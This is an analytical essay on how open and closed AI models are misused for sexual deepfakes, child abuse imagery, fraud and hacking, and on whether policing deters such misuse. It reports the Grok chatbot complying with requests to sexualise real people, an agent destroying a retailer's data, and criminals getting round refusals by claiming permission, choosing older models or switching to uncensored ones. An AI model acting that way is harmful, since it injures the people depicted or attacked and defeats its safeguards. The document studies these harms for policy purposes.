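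AI-generated material is still a very small part of what the charity deals with. It received 491 reports containing such material in 2025, up from 193, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). That is less than 0.2% of the 312,030 confirmed reports that year, a total given in The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). A single report can contain many images. The number of images also doesn't match the number of children, because some creators make large sets of images of the same child, as the charity noted in its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

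Analysts cannot see what people make on their own computers or share through encrypted networks, so the real total is certainly higher. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* gives figures for a service that lets British children report sexual images of themselves. Children made 420 reports of images they believed to be fake in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

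The Internet Watch Foundation called open-source systems "the tool of choice" for offenders who generate child sexual abuse imagery, because the systems run locally and nobody moderates them. Its analysts had seen offenders warn each other against services that run on a company's servers, such as xAI's Grok Imagine, for fear of being traced. Some forums banned users who tried such services. This is unusually direct evidence that monitoring influences which tools offenders choose, since the offenders explained their own choice. However, the evidence is limited to the forums that analysts read, and the foundation did not publish a count of images by model. Less careful offenders evidently do use hosted services. Indicator reported in January 2026 that the foundation had found sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13 made with Grok's app.

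Sharing also multiplies this harm. On one hidden forum in December 2025, Internet Watch Foundation analysts found 202 model variants available to members, some trained to reproduce the faces of known abuse victims. Popular threads for exchanging models had tens of thousands of views. A single upload can let strangers keep producing new abuse images of a victim who is now an adult, years after the abuse ended.

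### What developers leave out of a model

A developer who publishes weights can still choose what the model learns, even without control over who uses it. Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on web images that included a lot of pornography, and users could easily disable the safety filter. In November 2022, the company released a second version after filtering adult images out of the training data. Users complained, and the company appears to have included such images again for its next major model, SDXL, in July 2023.

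Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, compared what Civitai's users did with the three generations. They counted variants tagged for sexual content of any kind, most of which may have nothing to do with real people.

| Model | Adult images in the training data | Sexual variants | Sexual variants per 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | Largely unfiltered | 37,075 | 49 |
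| Stable Diffusion 2 | Filtered out | 186 | 20 |
| SDXL | Apparently included | 19,015 | 69 |

The drop from 37,075 to 186 exaggerates the effect of filtering. The ratios imply that Stable Diffusion 2 had only about 930 other variants, compared with some 75,000 for its predecessor, so people largely avoided it for other purposes too. The ratio to other variants is a fairer measure, and it fell by more than half. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledged that changes in the model's design or in users' tastes could also have contributed.

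It is also hard to say how much abuse the second version prevented, because anyone who disliked it could keep using the first. Filtering would presumably have prevented more if the company had done it from the start.

The developers of newer video models seem to have learned little from this. Kamachee and colleagues examined ten popular families of open video models and found that none of the developers reported testing whether their models could be fine-tuned for sexual uses. Alibaba's report on Wan had one sentence about filtering sexual material from the training data, and Wan still became the most popular choice for sexual videos on Civitai. All ten developers received a request for more information, and only one replied.

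Kamachee and colleagues argued that safeguards are still useful once one unsafe model is available, because extra effort puts off casual offenders, many of whom are teenagers with little technical skill. When a wave of sexual deepfakes hit more than 200 South Korean schools, universities and other institutions in 2024, over 80% of the people police arrested were teenagers, according to the Internet Watch Foundation. Extra effort probably does deter many such people, but less so where makers share finished variants of a model. Some makers also build websites on top of open models, so that visitors need no technical skill. Kamachee and colleagues cited a count of 24 million visitors to 34 providers of such images in September 2023.

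### Millions of images from a closed model

In the winter of 2025–26, a closed model caused abuse on a similar or larger scale. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X, where anyone could publicly ask it to alter a photograph. On 31 December, Musk posted a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Users then flooded Grok with requests to undress women and children in photographs, and it posted the results publicly.

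Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, about fourteen times as many as in the previous nine. They estimated that at least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made just over three million sexualised images of men, women and children, including about 23,000 of children. It extrapolated the figure for children from 101 images in a sample of 20,000. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 53% of some 20,000 images showed people in minimal clothing, a share between those implied by the other two estimates.

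These estimates depend on what counts as sexualised. The Center included swimwear, for instance. Some of the people depicted may also have asked for the pictures themselves. But even the lowest estimate is far higher than the 43,000 videos on MrDeepFakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, at the peak of its popularity in 2023.

From 31 December, abuse on X was easy and fashionable, and the site's owner was joking about it. The users themselves had presumably not become much worse people, so a developer who predicts how people will use a model from how they behaved last month could be badly wrong. Some of those who joined in may also have thought of it as a joke. If only people who intend harm count as malicious, part of this abuse came from the well-meaning majority.

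X restricted image requests to paying customers on 8 January, and the number of images then fell considerably. About a week later, X announced that Grok's account would no longer put real people in revealing clothes. Users could still make sexual images in private on Grok's own app and website.

The limits on X did not end the abuse. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, sampled two million public conversations with Grok from 19 February to 27 March and examined about 50,000 in which it had produced an image. An open model flagged suspicious cases and a researcher checked each one, confirming 1,526 conversations, or 3% of those examined, in which a user asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied. In 57 of these, the users presented themselves as the person in the picture. The rate can't be compared directly with the January estimates,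 which used broader definitions.

This study comes closer than any other to measuring the malicious share of an image model's users. The 1,526 cases came from 839 people, or 4.2% of everyone in the sample who had requested an image. Nine of them accounted for a fifth of the cases, and all 170 who appeared more than once accounted for 56%. The remaining 44% came from 669 people who appeared once each, so occasional offenders mattered here too. Some of those 669 had probably made other requests that the sample missed.

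Banning each account after its first confirmed case would have prevented 687 of the 1,526 cases, or 45%, if no banned user had opened a new account. X could have done this, unlike the developer of an open model.

The Grok scandal shows that keeping weights private does not protect anyone if the company sets weak limits. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) distinguishes harm that requires specialists to adapt a model from harm that a product makes possible "out of the box". Grok was an example of the second kind. An open model may need more work at first, but somebody who downloads an already adapted variant can make sexual deepfakes nearly as easily as Grok's users could. The larger difference is that X cut the abuse on its own site within about two weeks by changing its settings, while the first version of Stable Diffusion was still in use years after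 its developer had tried to replace it.

### What the well-meaning users did

On X, some of the pressure came from ordinary people. Women whose pictures Grok had altered objected publicly, and governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations. The abuse was visible, and people could blame a company that was able to act on it.

Complaints about individual images had achieved much less. Fontana and colleagues cited an earlier experiment in which researchers reported images to X as non-consensual nudity. X removed none of them within three weeks, but it quickly removed images reported as copyright breaches. X also refused to give Fontana and colleagues official access to its data and, according to Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*, blocked research by the organisation AlgorithmWatch. A well-meaning majority can report abuse, but X mostly didn't act on the reports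 until there was a scandal.

The websites that host variants of open models are the closest thing those models have to an operator. Hawkins and colleagues found no variants for realistic images of children on Civitai, which had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for abuse imagery. The site tolerated models of adults until May 2025, when it banned them under pressure from payment companies and new laws. Users then moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Cui and colleagues studied an archive where 63% of the sexual variants had been taken down elsewhere at least once.

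Most people disapprove of such imagery. In a poll for the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), 82% of British adults wanted the government to make sure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design. But few of them will ever see a private forum where it is shared, so they have little to report.

Some well-meaning users made the problem worse. Many of those who rejected Stable Diffusion 2 presumably wanted legal adult images or simply better pictures, but their complaints seem to have helped persuade Stability AI to give up the one safeguard that users could not switch off. Enthusiasts also write software and instructions that work equally well for abuse. Cui and colleagues found two detailed guides circulating on the 4chan board, one of which was a general video-making tutorial unrelated to sexual images.

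## Fraud and hacking with open language models

Misuse of language models leaves fewer traces than misuse of image models. A scam email written by a model looks much like one written by a fluent fraudster, and malicious code doesn't usually name the model used in writing it. Much of what researchers know about criminals' use of language models therefore comes from what criminals tell each other.

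### What criminals write about AI

Hughes and colleagues believe theirs is the first large study of these conversations. They used CrimeBB, a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre archive of more than 100 million posts from hacking and fraud forums and chat channels, spanning over 15 years. They searched it for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (getting a model to write software from plain-language requests). They kept the 97,895 matching threads that began between 1 November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. An update extended the collection to 10 July 2026 and 175,290 threads.

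Software sorted the threads by topic, and two researchers closely read 3,203 of the original set. They chose 300 at random and 300 from across the topics. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about AI-assisted programming. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions. The update added 575 threads.

The researchers ran gpt-oss on their own hardware to keep the data under their control, so the study is a small example of well-meaning use. About a fifth of the threads the model picked were irrelevant, and it put nearly all the rest in the wrong category. Its selection also made AI-assisted programming look much more common than it was, which the researchers discovered only by comparing the selection with the random sample.

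The researchers found a lot of excitement about AI on the forums, but little help for beginners. Most low-level cybercrime relies on ready-made scripts that anyone can buy or download, so a beginner doesn't gain much from a model that writes new ones. Beginners who tried using a model this way often ended up with programs they couldn't fix, and experienced members mocked them. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using a model to find a new software flaw. Many newcomers wanted the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge, and had no interest in talking to a chatbot instead.

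People who could already program saved some time, mainly on ordinary code, and many of their success stories were about legal jobs or hobbies. From January 2026, forum members widely adopted Claude for programming, as software companies were doing. But newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it, and several members announced finished products but then found they couldn't make money from them.

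AI helped most with old schemes that earn little per attempt and so need many attempts. Members filled websites with generated articles to collect advertising money, ran social media bots that behaved more like people, and used models in romance scams. One member who sold sexual content under an invented identity answered customers in a cloned voice and occasionally made video calls with a deepfaked face.

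AI did not always make these schemes more profitable. Google's AI summaries took visitors away from the spam websites, and some romance scammers complained that their potential victims now preferred chatbots. In terms of the harm formula, AI increased the number of attempts, but each attempt was worth less in some schemes.

The members also preferred mainstream products to tools made for crime. They often asked for free access to "dark AI" services, which sellers advertise as chatbots without restrictions, but hardly ever reported success. Discussion of these services declined after early 2024.

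The study covers only forums that anyone can join, so it leaves out invitation-only groups, professional gangs and government hackers. Someone with a profitable method also has a reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues replied that a method that works normally leads to a trade in tools and tutorials, and they found no such trade in AI tools for hacking. That is a good argument about small-time crime, where people make money by selling to each other, but it is weaker for a small, competent group that has nothing to sell.

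### Why working safeguards help both sides

Hughes and colleagues also found signs that the safeguards on mainstream models work. From late 2024, forum members complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. The researchers concluded that safeguards add enough trouble and expense to keep some kinds of abuse from growing, though a determined person can get around them. They also noted that police could monitor users through a mainstream chatbot.

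Forum members turned to sharing established jailbreaks for open models, which keep working because the models are "frozen in time". Critics of open release conclude that a developer who publishes weights gives up a valuable ability to block jailbreaks after release.

Defenders of release can point out that the same members found the open models slow, demanding to run and generally much worse. The study also found little evidence that AI of any kind had made unskilled members better hackers, so open models had apparently added little to what they could do.

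Both sides are right about 2024 and 2025, but the defenders' reading depends on open models being bad, and they are now only months behind closed ones. An offender refused by a closed model has a much better alternative than two years ago. This finding therefore counts more against releasing open models as they improve.

Models with their safeguards already removed are also easy to find. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. Many of their users presumably want fiction or fewer lectures from the model. But George Kurtz, chief executive of CrowdStrike, complained in November that "frontier capability is available to anyone, regardless of intent". CrowdStrike benefits from fear of hackers because it sells protection against them, but it had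 also signed the July letter in favour of open weights.

Other evidence suggests that safeguards on closed models do much less than Hughes and colleagues thought. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, described records of prompts that AI tools such as Claude Code and Gemini had left on criminals' computers. Talos, the research arm of the technology company Cisco, had collected them. Usually the user claimed to have permission, and the model complied. After a refusal, one user switched to an uncensored model, which did the task. Another met resistance only after the model had helped build the attack tool.

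The two studies probably disagree partly because they looked at different people. Talos studied people who were already carrying out malicious projects, which probably left out anyone who gave up at the first refusal. The forums overrepresent people having trouble, since people tend to post when something isn't working. Safeguards may well discourage many casual offenders while barely delaying committed ones. Both studies found that skill still matters. In the Talos records, beginners produced crude tools they couldn't improve, while experts built sophisticated ones.

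### Cases involving open models

The first criminal chatbots to attract attention were less original than advertised. The apparent makers of one, which Hughes and colleagues did not name, wrote on a forum that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". They said it ran on GPT-J 6B, an open model from 2021, and that anyone could get similar results with that model. In effect, they were arguing that their product added no marginal risk. They had a reason to play it down, since they were complaining about their treatment in the press, but more critical forum members had already reached the same conclusion. Hughes and colleagues also cited a 2023 study which found that 212 services selling access to jailbroken models all depended on eight underlying services.

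The trade in uncensored AI services has continued. Sophos' *Devil's advocate?* describes one called Luciferus, which someone was advertising on a hacking forum in 2026. But an advertisement is only evidence that someone hopes to find customers, and the earlier services attracted far more curiosity than successful use.

A better-documented case comes from Ukraine, where the government's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, discovered emails to officials on 10 July 2025 that contained a malicious program it called LAMEHUG. In findings published a week later, it attributed the program, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group linked to Russian military intelligence, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025). The Hacker News (2025) reported that one version had a file name suggesting an uncensored AI image generator, so the attackers apparently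 used interest in such tools as bait.

The malware LAMEHUG sent written descriptions of tasks to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, which replied with commands for the infected computer. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attack methods, records that these commands collected documents and information about the machine. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands* reported that IBM's security researchers considered this use of a model unique. They thought it might help attackers change tactics without sending a new program and make the malware harder to detect.

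The model probably added little to what APT28 could do. The descriptions were fixed in advance, and a competent programmer could have written the commands directly. The model also ran on Hugging Face's service, so the attackers depended on a company that could have cut off their access. LAMEHUG looks like an experiment by people who already knew how to break into computers.

A campaign against online shops in 2026 did far more damage. Sela (2026), in *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*, reconstructed it from a server that the security company Gambit had recovered. An operator who wrote short instructions in Chinese had been attacking hundreds of retailers since July, using AI agents that worked almost unattended. The agents stole the details of at least 600,000 unexpired credit cards from two companies and planted card-stealing code on the websites of five. Between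 10 and 15 September, the operator started 105 attacks and gained some access to at least 27 companies. In at least one case, an agent destroyed the victim's data while cleaning up after itself.

The open models GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro searched for weaknesses, and another DeepSeek model carried out break-ins. A closed model, Claude Opus 4.6, coordinated the work and did some of the hacking. The operator had settled on this older version because newer ones refused. The refusals had some effect but did not stop the campaign, because an older closed model and several open ones were still available.

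The operator probably spent between $12,000 and $18,000 on AI, or two to three cents for each stolen card. A completed scan of a target cost about $25 on average. Sela counted 1,951 human prompts to the coordinating agent, only a few for each target. One operator could therefore attack hundreds of companies without recruiting anyone, so the harm grew without more malicious users.

All the models came through OpenRouter, whose traffic study would probably have counted much of this campaign as ordinary programming.

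In November 2026 Google reported an attack that it believed was the first to run entirely without human involvement. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) described a system that watched for security fixes in widely used software, worked out which flaw each one repaired, and attacked computers that might not yet have the fix. Its targets included French media, entertainment and education websites. The system combined leading models with others that the attackers hosted themselves. The self-hosted models were almost certainly open-weight, because hosting a model requires having its weights.

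### What providers see and what they miss

Closed providers have published much larger numbers. In June 2026 Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity. Raj reports in *Can AI Make Anyone a Hacker?* that the proportion of users Anthropic classed as medium or high risk had risen from 33% to 56% in a year. This may mean that more dangerous people were using Claude, or that existing users had become more capable. But the proportion would also rise if Anthropic got better at recognising serious attackers or if minor offenders moved elsewhere.

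A closed provider can search its own records for abuse, whereas investigators usually learn about private use of open models only when they seize a computer, recover a server or find a model's name in malicious software. The gap between those 832 accounts and the handful of cases above therefore doesn't show that closed models are the bigger problem.

Suppose a thousand criminals use a closed service and another thousand run open models at home. If the provider catches half of the first group and investigators find one in a hundred of the second, the public record will contain 500 cases involving closed models and ten involving open ones, even if the two groups do the same amount of harm.

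| Case | Open model | Where the model ran | How people learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal chatbot | GPT-J 6B | Behind the sellers' chatbot | The apparent makers said so |
| LAMEHUG | Qwen2.5-Coder | Hugging Face's service | CERT-UA analysed the malware |
| Attacks on retailers | GLM and DeepSeek models | Through OpenRouter | Gambit recovered the operator's server |
| Attacks on French websites | Locally hosted models | Hardware the attackers controlled | Google examined the attackers' code and server |

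This short list over-represents the cases that are easiest to detect. In the LAMEHUG and retail cases, the attackers reached the open models through a company that could have cut them off. A careful criminal who ran the same models at home and never lost a server would not appear in the table.

The Talos records have a similar gap, because they came from tools that use cloud-based models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers other companies' tools as well as Google's own Gemini. Google can see what people ask Gemini, but for a model on someone else's machine it has to rely on what attackers leave behind.

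Some attackers avoid both detection and expense by using other people's models. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes a decoy that the security company Symantec disguised as an unprotected AI service. An attack program found the decoy and sent it the full instructions meant for a hijacked model, which were to plan break-ins, steal passwords and install software that mines cryptocurrency. The program was searching for privately run models that their owners had left exposed, like those in the Ollama survey, and for companies' paid accounts. If a provider noticed the abuse of a paid account, it would ban the company that owned the account.

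Publicity can also make misuse look more common than it is. Hughes and colleagues warned that security companies have an incentive to present a criminal's small experiment as a major trend. Gambit, Google, Cisco and Symantec all sell security products, which is a reason to be careful with their predictions. However, Gambit's discovery of card-stealing code on live websites is hard to dismiss as marketing.

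### The second half of 2026

Hughes and colleagues stopped collecting data in July 2026, the month of the retail campaign's earliest known attacks. They had found almost no discussion of using AI agents to run hacking operations, and their advice to governments and companies was "don't panic". The retail campaign and the attacks on French websites are examples of the kind of automation that was missing from the forums they studied.

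Other reports suggest that experienced attackers are carrying out more attacks. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, found that hacking groups linked to the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). DeepSeek's models were popular with Chinese hackers because they perform well and are easy to customise, though the researchers could not always tell which model a group had used. There may also have been other reasons for the increase, such as new orders from the government.

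Google counted 22 previously unknown software flaws that attackers exploited in August 2026, Otto reported. Earlier in the year, the count was 11 a month, and in 2025 it averaged eight. One month is weak evidence of a trend, and the count doesn't show how many of the attackers used AI, let alone an open model. Still, one would expect such a rise if AI were making flaws easier to find.

Beginners show less sign of change. After the developers of the programming language PHP fixed two serious flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days. Most did not work, and Google thought AI had probably written them. That fits the Cambridge finding that people without much skill can produce a lot of code, but little of it useful. Research from around the Black Hat security conference in August also suggested that AI was making familiar attacks faster and more numerous without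 replacing them, according to THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026).

In September, Google warned that criminals and state-backed groups were increasingly using AI to automate and expand their attacks (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*). But an attacker with few resources can still be skilled. The operator of the retail campaign spent less than many small businesses spend on advertising, yet knew which weaknesses to ask about and what to do after getting in.

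Open models have become more useful for hacking, mainly to people who already know how to attack computers. They can now do much of the work of a serious break-in, which Hughes and colleagues had no evidence of criminals achieving. It is still unclear whether open models have turned many harmless people into successful criminals. Even if they haven't, the change matters for the majority argument, because a few skilled attackers can now make many more attempts while the malicious share of users stays the same.

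At least one developer of open models, Moonshot, has tried to limit what attackers gain by removing material related to hacking from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raj reported that this lowered the model's score for finding and exploiting software flaws from 90.5% to 81% in the company's own tests. The model failed about twice as often, but an attacker who pays around $25 per target can easily afford to try again.

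## Whether deterrence works on people who run models privately

Moonshot tried to prevent misuse by making its model worse at hacking. Governments can also try to deter misuse by making people expect to be caught and punished. Jeremy Howard wanted governments to punish harmful uses instead of restricting models, which relies heavily on deterrence. Someone who runs a model at home has less reason to expect to be caught than someone who types requests into a company's chatbot.

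### What deters people

*Deterrence*, a chapter by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, restates the main conclusion of his 2013 research review, that the certainty of apprehension deters people, "not the severity of the ensuing legal consequence". An offender's chance of punishment is the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the chances of prosecution once caught, conviction once prosecuted, and a sentence once convicted. Nearly all the evidence for deterrence concerns the chance of getting caught.

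Harsher penalties have had disappointing results. In Richmond, Virginia, much longer sentences for gun crimes had no apparent deterrent effect. Young people in Florida did not noticeably offend less when they turned 18 and began to face adult courts. California's "three strikes" law did better. People who risked 25 years or more for their next serious crime had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people who did not, but the cost of imprisoning people for that long probably far exceeded the benefit. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), the US National Institute of Justice's summary of the 2013 review, gives one explanation, which is that criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes. Nagin added that people can lose their job and their friends' respect after an arrest, whatever the sentence.

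Police on the street deter crime. When extra officers patrolled the centre of Washington during terrorism alerts, crime there fell. Nagin thinks police deter mainly as "sentinels", whose presence discourages crime beforehand, and much less by solving crimes afterwards. When the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the country's entire police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply, but fraud was less affected. This suggests that AI misuse will be harder to deter, because it has more in common with fraud than with robbery.

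A potential offender can respond only to the risk they perceive. In surveys, people who think they would get caught report less offending, or less intention to offend. But their beliefs may have little to do with the real risk. *Arrested Development*, a critique of deterrence research, cites several studies that looked for a connection between the two and found none. *Reassessing the missing link in general deterrence research* (2022) corrected for a source of error in how researchers measure perceived risk and still found a mismatch. Apel's *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime* is more optimistic, concluding that people know the legal penalties imperfectly but respond to changes in enforcement, especially for things they do themselves. These findings are compatible if most people have no idea how often the police catch burglars, but burglars notice when enforcement against burglary increases.

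### Obstacles and displacement

Deterrence relies on people's fear of being caught, whereas a barrier makes the offence harder. A camera stops only a burglar who worries about being recorded, while a locked door can stop even one who is certain of escaping. A closed AI service can both deter misuse and make it harder, because it can record who made a request and refuse to fulfil it.

A government can also restrict every user's access to a closed model at once. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to two of its models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers. Nobody could have switched off a model whose weights were already on thousands of private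 computers.

Both obstacles and deterrence may simply move crime elsewhere, which criminologists call displacement. Studies of ordinary policing have found surprisingly little displacement to nearby streets. In one randomised experiment, police roughly doubled their patrols at some of the highest-crime places in Minneapolis, and calls about crime there fell by 6 to 13%. Nagin cites a review of nine such evaluations, seven of which found significant reductions. None found much displacement, and in some cases crime fell on nearby streets too.

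Offenders who are blocked can move to another website much more easily than to another neighbourhood. The Internet Watch Foundation found that fear of being traced kept some makers of child abuse imagery away from hosted image generators, but the fear doesn't seem to have stopped them from making the imagery with open models. If no good open model had been available, the same fear might have prevented more of the abuse.

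### The takedown of attack-for-hire websites

The closest online test of deterrence involves attack-for-hire websites such as StressSquadZ, which knock a target offline for a few dollars. Many customers are teenagers who want to force an opponent out of a video game. Researchers can measure this crime unusually well, partly by running decoy computers that look useful to attackers and record attempts to use them.

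On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 of these services, about half of those then operating. US authorities charged six people, and British police arrested an 18-year-old. A second wave of seizures on 5 May 2023 took 13 addresses from 11 services, nine of which had already lost one in December. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) also set up fake attack services, let people register, and then warned them that they were breaking the law.

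For *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), Vu, Kristoff and colleagues logged visits to the seized addresses and collected two years of attack records from decoys, a security company and the services themselves. They also read hacking forums and more than 34,000 messages from the services' chat channels.

Of the 48 services in the first wave, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 in the second wave came back, typically within two days. But the replacement sites struggled to attract customers. After the first wave, they had 80 to 90% fewer visits than the old ones.

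Attacks fell after the first wave in all four sets of records. The last column of this table comes from the researchers' statistical models, which account for seasonal patterns and the existing trend.

| Source of the count | Weekly attacks before | Weekly attacks after | Fall | Fall allowing for season and trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | 45,000 | 25,000 | 44% | 39% |
| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 | 40,000 | 50% | 43% |
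| Netscout, a security company | 100,000 | 70,000 | 30% | 16% |
| The services' own figures | 55 million | 45 million | 18% | 13% |

The Netscout row covers only the type of attack these services most often sell. Other types also fell, but the declines were not statistically significant. Vu and colleagues put the overall reduction at 20 to 40%, lasting about six weeks at most. The second wave had no clear effect on attacks.

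Even the first result may overstate the takedown's effect, because attacks often decline around Christmas. In two of the four datasets, attacks had also dropped significantly the previous Christmas, when there was no takedown. The researchers therefore treated their estimate as an upper bound. Some of them had helped the police with the operation, which if anything makes the discouraging result more believable.

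It is hard to say how much of the reduction was due to deterrence. Seizing a website stops customers from buying attacks there, whether or not they are afraid. The arrests and fake sites were meant to frighten people, and some evidence suggests they did. Five years earlier, forum members had mostly talked about how incompetent the British police were. After the takedowns, more of them feared arrest, and far fewer claimed that the services were legal. Some operators left the business, and one wrote that the income was "risky and unsustainable". But attacks recovered. Two services that accounted for more than half of self-reported attacks survived both waves, and new ones appeared. The people who became frightened may have been the least committed ones, whom others soon replaced.

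Police have continued to act against DDoS services. In September 2026 the US Justice Department seized NightmareStresser, which had already lost a web address in 2022 and reportedly had more than 550,000 users (Greig, 2026, *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*). That April, an operation involving more than 20 countries had identified about 75,000 users of such services and led to four arrests. The Justice Department had charged 12 people in eight years with helping to provide these attacks, so an operator who knew these figures might reasonably think prosecution unlikely.

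Persistent policing may be having some effect. Woollacott (2026), in *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control*, reported that the number of attacks might be falling, partly because of the police, but that attacks were becoming more intense as criminals used huge networks of hijacked machines. If so, fewer attacks won't necessarily mean less harm. Vu and colleagues would still count it as a success if only skilled people could launch these attacks.

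### Warning people before they start

*Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) compared several ways of policing the same market between 2016 and 2019. Three of the five arrest campaigns, with 38 of the 45 arrests, made no significant difference to the number of attacks. Prison sentences had no consistent effect, and longer ones worked no better. Attacks fell by 25% for two weeks after the arrests of Webstresser's operators, much less than the 60% drop that Musotto and Wall reported. In the Netherlands, whose police had led the case, attacks rose by 144%, probably in protest.

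Removing things that many criminals relied on worked better. In 2016, after pressure from US police, a large hacking forum closed the section where attack services advertised, and attacks fell by about 28%. In December 2018, an FBI operation that included seizing 15 web addresses and making three arrests reduced attacks by 39% for about two months. Collier and colleagues found that the operation persuaded several people who maintained the services' servers to quit. Maintaining the servers was tedious and few people knew how to do it, and smaller services depended on the larger ones because they resold their attacks.

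The cheapest measure was an advertising campaign that cost a few thousand pounds. From December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA paid for Google advertisements that appeared when people in Britain aged 16 to 24 searched for attack services. The advertisements told them that such attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets had been rising steadily, but during the campaign they almost stopped growing, while attacks on American targets kept increasing. The researchers used the victim's country as a guide to the attacker's because online games usually match players with others in the same country.

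The comparison was between countries and wasn't randomised, so something else happening in Britain at the same time may have caused the difference. Vu and colleagues also note that the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended, and that similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results. Still, it makes sense that a warning would work on these customers, since many were young, had little attachment to the hobby and wrongly believed it was legal. Collier and colleagues thought these traits explained the result better than fear of punishment alone.

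The same approach might work on a teenager who searches for a way to undress a classmate in a photograph, but it would have to reach them before they get a suitable model, because after that they no longer need to search.

### What outsiders can see

Whether the police can deter people who use open models depends on which of their actions anyone else can observe.

| Step | Who could notice |
|---|---|
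| Downloading a model | The hosting site, which sees countless harmless users do the same |
| Removing safeguards or generating material at home | Almost nobody, unless someone else gets access to the computer |
| Renting hardware or using a hosted model | The company that provides it |
| Sharing images or an altered model | The hosting site, other members and sometimes the victim |
| Selling images or a service | Customers and payment companies |
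| Sending scams or attacking a network | Victims, email providers and security companies |
| Buying materials for a weapon | Suppliers |

Private generation is the hardest step to deter. Suppose an offence is worth $1,000 to someone, and getting caught would be as bad for them as losing $50,000. If they think the chance of getting caught is 5%, the expected loss is $2,500, so the offence isn't worth it. If they think the chance is one in 10,000, the expected loss is only $5. Doubling the penalty would raise that to $10, so harsher sentences for private use would probably achieve very little.

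Most of the harm, however, happens at steps that other people can see. A fraudulent email does no harm until it reaches a victim, and malicious code has to reach someone else's computer. Running the model privately therefore hides only the preparation for fraud and hacking. Sexual images are different, because a man can make thousands of pictures of a colleague without showing them to anyone, and the colleague will never know.

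Investigators who notice an attack must also identify the attacker. If they notice one attack in five and identify the attacker in one in twenty of those cases, the attacker has a 1% chance of getting caught. That chance is even lower when the attacker is in another country. The attack sellers whom Collier and colleagues interviewed thought that police rarely made arrests across borders, and those outside the United States and Europe felt fairly safe.

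A private model may also remove some of the steps that other people could see. Someone who wanted a sexual image of an acquaintance used to have to ask a stranger on a forum to make it, and a criminal who couldn't program had to hire someone who could. The person they asked or hired might have refused, talked to the police or been an undercover officer.

Customers of the attack services were careless about privacy. Only about 2% of visits to the seized addresses came through public proxies, which hide a visitor's location, and Vu and colleagues found none through Tor, a network built for anonymity. Someone equally careless who runs a model at home still gets a good deal of privacy.

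### Laws and removals

Lawmakers have mostly targeted the steps that other people can see, such as publishing. The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It does not punish someone who makes an image and keeps it private. Britain went further the same year and made it an offence to create, or ask someone else to create, such an image of an adult without their consent. In February 2025 the British government also introduced a bill against possessing, making or supplying AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse imagery, with a maximum sentence of five years.

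A ban on private creation or possession has some use. Police who search a computer for another reason can charge the owner with what they find, and the law may discourage people who had assumed they were doing nothing illegal. But the ban is unlikely to deter someone who already knows the act is wrong and sees no way of getting caught. The ban on supplying tools is more promising, because suppliers have to find customers and each supplier may have many.

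Nobody appears to have measured whether these laws reduced the number of images. Measuring this would be hard because researchers can't use a decoy to count images made at home.

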